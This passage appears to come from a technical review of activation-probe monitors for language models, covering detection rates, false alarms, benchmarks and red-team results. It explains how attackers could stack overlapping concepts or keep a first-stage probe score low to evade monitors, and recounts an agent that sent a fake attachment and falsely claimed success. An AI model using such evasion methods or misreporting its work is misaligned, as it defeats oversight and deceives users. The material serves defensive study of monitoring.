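| Probe design | Chunks | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent memory (the Iris Cyber Probe) | 0.884 | 0.950 |
| Full attention over earlier tokens | 0.871 | 0.951 |
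| Small neural network, one token at a time | 0.835 | 0.939 |
| Attention weighting with fixed weights for each token | 0.786 | 0.930 |

All four designs are similarly good at recognising that a transcript contains harm, but they differ much more in how well they locate it. Attention weighting, the rule that missed most of the very long attacks in the Gemini study, was the worst at locating harm. It is prone to dilution, and an earlier harmful request can also keep its score high during a harmless reply.

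The training labels mattered even more. The team trained pairs of otherwise identical recurrent probes, one on chunk labels and the other on a single label per transcript. In one pair, the chunk-trained probe scored 0.900 on request chunks, against 0.641 for the transcript-trained probe. But the transcript-trained probe was slightly better at ranking whole transcripts, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. The better choice of labels therefore depends on whether the monitor has to stop a session or locate the harmful part of it.

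A probe trained only on red-team transcripts did poorly on transcripts from other sources. It scored 0.698 on chunks of transcripts from deployment and vendors, while a probe trained on about as many chunks from all the sources scored 0.836. Whether the tools in the training transcripts were real or simulated made little difference.

### False alarms inside harmful transcripts

At the 5% setting, the Iris Cyber Probe flagged 0.80% of the chunks in harmless transcripts, but 21.0% of the chunks labeled harmless in transcripts that also contained harm. Part of this gap comes from the labels, since many of the flagged chunks in harmful transcripts appeared to be harmful when Alfano and colleagues inspected them. Others may have scored high because the probe's memory, or Beam's activations, still carried information from an earlier harmful request. Harmless steps in a harmful task are also likely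 to share its subject, which could raise their scores. Without corrected labels, it is impossible to say how much each cause contributes.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether one counts chunks or transcripts. Among the entirely harmless transcripts, alarms occurred in 0.80% of chunks and 5.4% of transcripts. These rates imply about 370 flagged chunks, concentrated in about 190 of the 3,454 transcripts. If each flagged chunk had been in a different transcript, nearly 11% of transcripts would have had an alarm.

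At a single threshold, the probe's false-alarm rate varied widely by type of transcript. It flagged 2.5% of harmless transcripts from red-teaming, 6.9% from deployment, 9.6% from one vendor, and 19.3% from another. The last figure is imprecise, with a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points. Gao found similar variation in AgentDojo, where the text-based monitor flagged 14.3% of safe cases in the simulated Slack workspace but 2.7% overall.

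Whether the user or the agent wrote the text made less difference. At the 5% setting, the probe caught 94.7% of harmful requests and 92.4% of harmful chunks written by the agent. At the 1% setting, it caught 71.4% and 62.3%, a wider gap. The team set separate thresholds for the two roles because harmless requests and harmless agent text have different ranges of scores.

An alarm can also come too late. The probe's first alarm came before the first harmful chunk in 10% of harmful transcripts, during it in 56%, and after it in 28%, by which time the agent may already have acted. In the remaining 6%, the probe never raised an alarm.

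### Replaying successful attacks

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, had used an automated attacker called Shade against Beam without the probe. Of 15,507 attempts to elicit 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, 1,282 (8.27%) succeeded. Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attempts through Beam with the probe running. The probe flagged 1,171 before the answer began and another 24 during it. If every alarm had stopped the attack, the success rate would have been 0.56%.

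Shade received no feedback from the probe, so its attacks were not designed to avoid detection. The 87 remaining attacks were spread over 16 of the 88 behaviours. An attacker who could find and reuse one of these attacks would succeed more often than average.

### Probes for misleading reports

The harm in an agent transcript may be a false report about what the agent did, which a monitor can recognise only by comparing the report with earlier steps. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collects such cases from nine models working in simulated everyday applications. In one task, an agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent created a text file with the original filename, sent it, and told the user that it had sent the printable label.

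The benchmark has 477 tasks, each of which puts some pressure on the agent to mislead, such as a conflicting order from an authority or a tool that returns bad data. A language model compared the agents' reports with the record of their actions and labelled the misleading reports. The team ran the transcripts, which averaged 16 turns, through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained linear probes on its activations rather than the agents' own. Each transcript's score was the highest probe score on any token the agent wrote.

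On transcripts from Gemini agents, 37 with false claims and 295 without, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. Zhang and colleagues give its detection rate per transcript, but set its thresholds by the share of neutral turns flagged. They don't report how many honest transcripts it flagged. The AUROC nevertheless provides an upper limit at some thresholds. Whenever the probe flags an honest transcript and misses a deceptive one, the honest one has the higher score, and such pairs can make up at most 1 − 0.979 = 2.1% of all pairs. Therefore

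share of honest transcripts flagged × share of deceptive transcripts missed ≤ 0.021

| Neutral turns flagged | Deceptive transcripts caught | Honest transcripts flagged, upper limit | Honest transcripts flagged if 16 turns were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 2.6% | 15% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 4.9% | 28% |
| 5% | 100% | No limit from the AUROC | 56% |

At the first two thresholds, the upper limits are far below the rates expected if turns were independent, so false alarms must be concentrated in a few transcripts. At the third, the probe catches every deceptive transcript, but given the published figures, it could flag either few honest transcripts or a great many. A combined detector, which also looks for evasive wording and omissions, caught only 35.9% of misleading transcripts at the 2% threshold. Nearly all the deceptive examples were false claims, so the test provides little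 evidence about omissions.

### False alarms by length and by density

Of these three projects, only Alfano and colleagues' reports false alarms by transcript length. The team ran the Iris Cyber Probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens. At a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it flagged 0.56% of the sessions, compared with 1.62% for the probe with attention weighting. It also raised fewer false alarms than that probe in sessions longer than 128,000 tokens. The rate is far below 5% because the team set the threshold on harder material.

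But a 0.56% rate means false alarms in only 18 sessions, divided among six length groups, which is too few to show how the rate changes with length. The result does rule out a failure like that of the 20-head maximum in the Gemini study. Longer coding sessions may also involve different work from shorter ones.

None of the three studies counted active concepts or reported false alarms by concept density. A step that combines code, an error message and a stranger's email may activate more concepts at once than ordinary conversation does. Interference may have contributed to the excess false alarms on AgentDojo, but so may a difference in subject matter between the two sets of tasks. The low false-alarm rate on coding sessions doesn't rule out interference, because those sessions may have contained few activations with many concepts, or few concepts that overlap with cyber misuse.

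The existing transcripts could help settle this. The comparison of active concepts proposed earlier for misspelled messages would also work here, using flagged and unflagged tokens from the same transcript, matched for speaker, subject and position.

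## Inputs built to mislead the monitor

The last premise of the worry is that an attacker can choose extra concepts that all push the monitor's reading in the same direction, and so decide whether the monitor raises a false alarm or misses real harm. In ordinary text, the concepts that appear together depend on the subject and the writer, and nobody picks them for their effect on a monitor.

### Chosen overlaps add up

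Suppose 20 concepts are active at strength 1, and each overlaps with a probe by 0.05, either positively or negatively. If all the overlaps are positive, they raise the reading by 20 × 0.05 = 1, as much as the dangerous concept would at full strength. If all are negative, they can cancel the reading from a dangerous concept that is present. If each overlap is equally likely to be positive or negative, the typical shift is only √20 × 0.05 = 0.22. The reading would then rise by 0.5 or more about 2% of the time, and all 20 overlaps would be positive about one time in a million.

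An overlap of 0.05 is about three times the typical value for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, so most concepts wouldn't reach it. But in a model with a million concepts in random directions, roughly 700 would overlap with a given probe by at least +0.05, and another 700 by −0.05 or below. Activating just the eight with the largest positive overlaps would raise the reading by more than 0.5, so the input wouldn't need to be dense. A random set would need about 1,000 active concepts to typically shift the reading that much.

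The lower bound that Garg and colleagues proved implies that if a layer is too narrow, at least one probe has *k* concepts that push it the same way. The proof doesn't show which probe this is or which way the concepts push it, and the probe might detect something unrelated to safety, such as French poetry. The bound therefore doesn't establish whether a particular monitor is vulnerable.

The arithmetic also assumes that an attacker can activate concepts one at a time, but every word in a text activates several concepts and changes how the model represents the words after it. The attacker would need a text that activates the extra concepts at the token where the monitor reads the dangerous one and still gets the model to answer the request. The attacker also has to know which overlaps are positive and which are negative, or work this out from the monitor's decisions.

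### Attacks on small networks

The clearest evidence that attacks can use interference comes from networks small enough for researchers to know every concept direction. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a simple task, which was to pick the class with the most evidence in an input that contains some evidence for each of several classes. The network compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, so the class directions have to overlap. The team then looked for adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that the network gets wrong even though the right answer hasn't changed.

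Let *x* be the input, *h* = *Ex* its compressed version, and *w*·*h* the score of a class with direction *w*. An attacker wants to raise the score of class A relative to class B with a change of length η. The best change is

δ = η *E*ᵀ(*w*_A − *w*_B)/‖*E*ᵀ(*w*_A − *w*_B)‖

The attacker changes each input number in proportion to how much its direction in the compressed layer overlaps with the difference between the two class directions. If the direction of an unrelated class C overlaps with that difference, the best attack changes the evidence for C too.

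For example, let A's direction be (1, 0), B's (0, 1) and C's (0, −1), so that evidence for C lowers B's score. An input with evidence of 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and none for C belongs to B, and the network classifies it correctly. The formula raises the evidence for A and C and lowers it for B by equal amounts. If each change is 0.035, the evidence becomes 0.935 for A, 0.965 for B and 0.035 for C. The input still belongs to B, but B's score is 0.965 − 0.035 = 0.93, just below A's 0.935, so the network classifies it as A. If C had its own dimension, B's score would be 0.965 and the network would still be right.

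Stevinson and colleagues compared the attacks the formula predicts with those found by a standard automated search that didn't use it. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. For random directions, it was 0.00. Shi and colleagues caution that the formula alone doesn't establish that superposition causes the vulnerability, because it gives the best attack on any linear network of this kind, whether or not the directions overlap.

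The control experiments are more convincing. When the compressed layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network represented the classes in directions perpendicular to one another, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Adding classes without adding dimensions made the networks steadily easier to fool. When the team forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

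The team also tested whether an attack on one network works on another, which matters to an attacker who can't inspect the target. Each test used two networks with different random starting points. When the evidence for different classes varied independently in the training data, each network arranged its class directions differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes came in pairs that tended to occur together, 33% transferred. When the classes were arranged in a circle and each tended to occur with its neighbours, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% transferred.

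This could be a problem for monitors, because language models train on much the same text and may arrange their concepts similarly. But a probe's vector also depends on the examples its developer chose, so two companies' probes could have different weak points even on similar models.

### Image classifiers, and whether superposition is to blame

Stevinson and colleagues next trained image classifiers on four standard collections of pictures, with a bottleneck of varying width just before the final decision. For each successful attack, they measured how far the altered pixels pushed towards every class. They compared this with how much each class direction overlapped with the difference between the wrong class and the right one. (They left those two classes out, because they would match by design.)

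On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with a bottleneck of 2 dimensions and 0.16 with 10. One attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also pushed it towards "ship" and away from "horse", as the overlaps predicted. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The strongest correlation came from a poor classifier. With 2 dimensions, it was 59% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 89% with 10.

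Even without a deliberate bottleneck, stronger weight decay (the penalty on large weights) concentrated 95% of the variation in the activations in 6 dimensions instead of 29. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Overlap between classes therefore shapes the attacks, but removing most of it didn't make the classifiers safe. Shi and colleagues note that robustness to attack stayed low and roughly flat as the bottleneck changed. Some interference may have remained in earlier layers, which the test didn't examine. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for this kind of vulnerability, but they don't claim it is necessary.

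Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks to store 100 concepts in 20 dimensions and varied how often each concept was active. The networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Elhage and colleagues had earlier found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed in similar networks. Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect by training the toy networks on attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training. This made the networks more robust and reduced their superposition.

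Gorton and Lewis's evidence from ResNet18, a standard image classifier, is indirect because nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network. With the same number of active concepts, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately than those of normally trained ones. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that the adversarially trained versions have less superposition.

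They also found that, at the last layer they measured, ordinary images activated 126 concepts on average and images altered by a strong, multi-step attack activated 351, or 2.8 times as many. At earlier layers, the same attack raised the count by 12% to 39%. A simpler one-step attack raised the count at the last layer by less than 2%. As in the typo experiments, some of the extra concepts may only reflect gaps in the autoencoder's dictionary.

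Evidence from other networks complicates the causal claim. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the number of concepts a layer uses by the formula

effective number of concepts = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is concept *i*'s share of all concept strength across many inputs. Ten equally used concepts give 10, and one dominant concept gives a number close to 1. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should lower this number. It did so for hard tasks or small networks, but for easy tasks in networks with room to spare, it could raise the number while making the network more robust. This is a count over a whole dataset, so it doesn't show how many concepts were active at once.

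Even where robustness and low superposition go together, the low superposition could be partly a by-product of robustness rather than its cause. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop features that small input changes easily disrupt, so it has fewer features to store and needs less superposition. But the dropped features had more interference than the ones the network kept, so interference may still help determine which features are fragile.

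### Choosing concepts in language models

An attacker can change an image by tiny amounts but can't add a fraction of a word to a text. The toy and image results therefore don't show that an attacker could produce the required combination of concepts in text. Two lines of work on language models come closer to showing this, though neither tested a safety monitor.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, predicted which combinations of concepts a model would get wrong without running the model on the combinations. A question about the birth year of the author of *1984*, for instance, combines a question about the book's author with one about George Orwell's birth year. The team took a direction *a* from the model's activations for each part and computed

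interference score = the largest value, over the parts *i*, of (1/*n*) Σ |cos(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)|

where *n* is the number of directions and the sum runs over all the others. They kept only questions whose parts the model could answer separately, so that a wrong answer meant it had failed to combine them.

The score ranked difficulty well. When the team grouped two-part questions by score, the correlation between a group's score and the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B was −0.855. Two larger models showed a similar pattern. The score also predicted errors on factual questions in other languages. There it was based on the overlap between a fact's direction in English and the directions typical of the target language. It beat the baseline for every language and model except Chinese in Qwen2.5 14B. In toy networks that learned to follow short commands, the result held after checks for command length and how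 often concepts appeared together in training.

Still, this score would be of limited use to someone trying to fool a monitor. It takes absolute values, so it can't predict whether the monitor's reading will go up or down. Combining concepts that interfere with each other may make the monitor misread a request, but it may also make the model worse at answering it. Developers could adapt the idea more easily, by measuring which concepts overlap most with their probe and writing test cases around those.

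Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, did choose text by overlap. Using autoencoders for two small models, they looked for pairs of concepts with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions. They then placed text associated with one concept before a prompt and checked whether words related to the other became more likely. In Llama 3.1 70B, text from strongly overlapping concepts brought place names into the 30 most likely next words in 28.2% of cases. The figure was 24.5% for random text and 37.2% for text from the target concept.

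Across three kinds of target and three larger models, strongly overlapping text outperformed random text by 0.3 to 6.0 percentage points. In two of these nine comparisons, weakly overlapping text did slightly better than strongly overlapping text. These effects are small given how large the overlaps were. "Strong" meant an overlap of at least 0.5 in one of the small models and 0.3 in the other, while random directions in models of that size typically overlap by about 0.04. But the larger models may arrange these concepts differently, and the experiment doesn't show whether the effects of several concepts add up.

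### What attacks on monitors show

In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that probes caught most ordinary jailbreaks, usually 90% or more at a 1% false-alarm rate, but missed inputs optimised to evade them. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) tested a probe that detects high-stakes interactions, like that of McKenzie and colleagues. They found that language models could write inputs that caused false alarms and misses without access to the probe's internals.

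Neither result shows that stacked concepts were responsible. Optimisation keeps any change that helps an input mislead the monitor. Such changes may add many small overlaps, weaken the harm concept itself, or exploit a shortcut that the probe learned in training. The failures that Blandfort and Graham describe look mostly like learned shortcuts, in which the probe responds more to a subject's vocabulary and tone than to what is at stake.

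A sparse autoencoder could help to separate these explanations. With the probe vector scaled as before, the difference in reading between an input and its altered version is

change in reading = Δ*z*ᵢ + Σ Δ*z*ⱼ(*b*ᵢ·*a*ⱼ) + change in the unexplained part

where Δ*z* is the change in a concept's strength. If the first term accounts for most of a miss, the altered text has weakened the harm concept. If the sum does, and many concepts each contribute a little, the concepts are stacking. If one or two concepts dominate the sum, density has little to do with it. A large unexplained part would mean that the autoencoder can't answer the question.

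Monitors can fail badly without any optimisation against them. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tests monitors on requests reworded so that harmful ones look harmless and harmless ones look harmful. On ordinary requests, the activation monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On the reworded ones, a published activation monitor called Latent Guard scored between 0.54 and 0.71, depending on the model. A word-counting classifier reached 0.75, so the wording still contained evidence that Latent Guard wasn't using. Increasing Latent Guard's training data from 100 to 2,000 examples per class raised its score only from 0.63 to 0.65. It caught 23% of harmful requests, while the models' own refusals caught 32% at the same false-alarm rate.

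### A defence under sustained attack

The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is part of a system that people have tried to break. Cunningham and colleagues built the system to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its predecessor checked the user's prompt and the model's answer separately, so it could miss an answer whose meaning depended on the prompt. The new classifiers check each part of the answer together with the conversation so far.

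During training, the probe averages its scores over the latest 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅)/16

The score averages readings over 16 tokens, so a single crowded activation contributes only a sixteenth of it. An attacker would usually have to raise the reading over a run of tokens to cause a false alarm, and would have to keep every 16-token average low to hide a harmful answer. The deployed system uses a moving average instead, because that requires storing only one number between tokens.

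The team also changed the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

loss = Σ *u*ₜ × *error*ₜ, where *u*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ)/Σ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ)

Here *error*ₜ is −log *p*ₜ for a harmful exchange and −log(1 − *p*ₜ) for a harmless one, where *p*ₜ is the sigmoid of *z̄*ₜ. The number τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

The weights *u*ₜ address a problem with labels that cover a whole exchange. Two conversations may open with the same harmless words before one turns harmful. An ordinary loss would train the probe to give the shared opening a probability of harm of about 0.5, because half of its examples are labeled harmful. With the new weights, a low-scoring opening contributes little to the loss, so the probe can give it a low probability of harm and raise that probability only if the conversation turns harmful.

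Suppose, for example, that 10 of the 100 averaged scores in an exchange are +2 and the other 90 are −4:

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.63 | 0.21 |
| Harmless | 0.23 | 2.08 |

With equal weights, training would mostly push up the 90 low scores in the harmful exchange, even though those scores may be correct. The new weights shift training toward lowering the ten high scores in the harmless exchange, any of which could interrupt a real user.

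Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. Smoothing and the new weights each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most. The probe also did better the more layers it read. When it read all of them, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. Reading many layers might also make stacking harder, because concepts chosen for how they overlap at one layer may overlap differently at another, but the team didn't test this. The probe did, however, flag harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

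In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with a text classifier helped because their errors were less similar than those of two text classifiers. An attacker whose exchange reaches the second stage has to mislead both. But if the attacker keeps the probe's score below the first threshold, the exchange never reaches the text classifier.

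The team measured robustness by inviting people to find jailbreaks that worked on eight target questions. They classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
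| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in computation. The final system uses about a fortieth as much as the single classifier and an eighth as much as the cascade without a probe. Its refusal rate of 0.05%, about one exchange in 2,000, comes from a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That rate includes correct refusals, so the system wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of traffic. The version of the previous generation in these tests already refused only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than the earlier comparison with 0.38% suggests. Both systems in the middle of the table had lower refusal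 rates than the final one.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. One discovery is too few to show that the probe made the system more robust. If the final system had the same vulnerability rate as the cascade without a probe, and attempts were independent, red-teamers would have found at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. At the previous generation's rate, the chance would be about 12%.

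A bounty programme can also miss attacks that exist. Participants also found no universal jailbreak for the cascade without a probe that produced answers about as detailed as an unprotected model's. Expert red-teamers outside the programme later found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.
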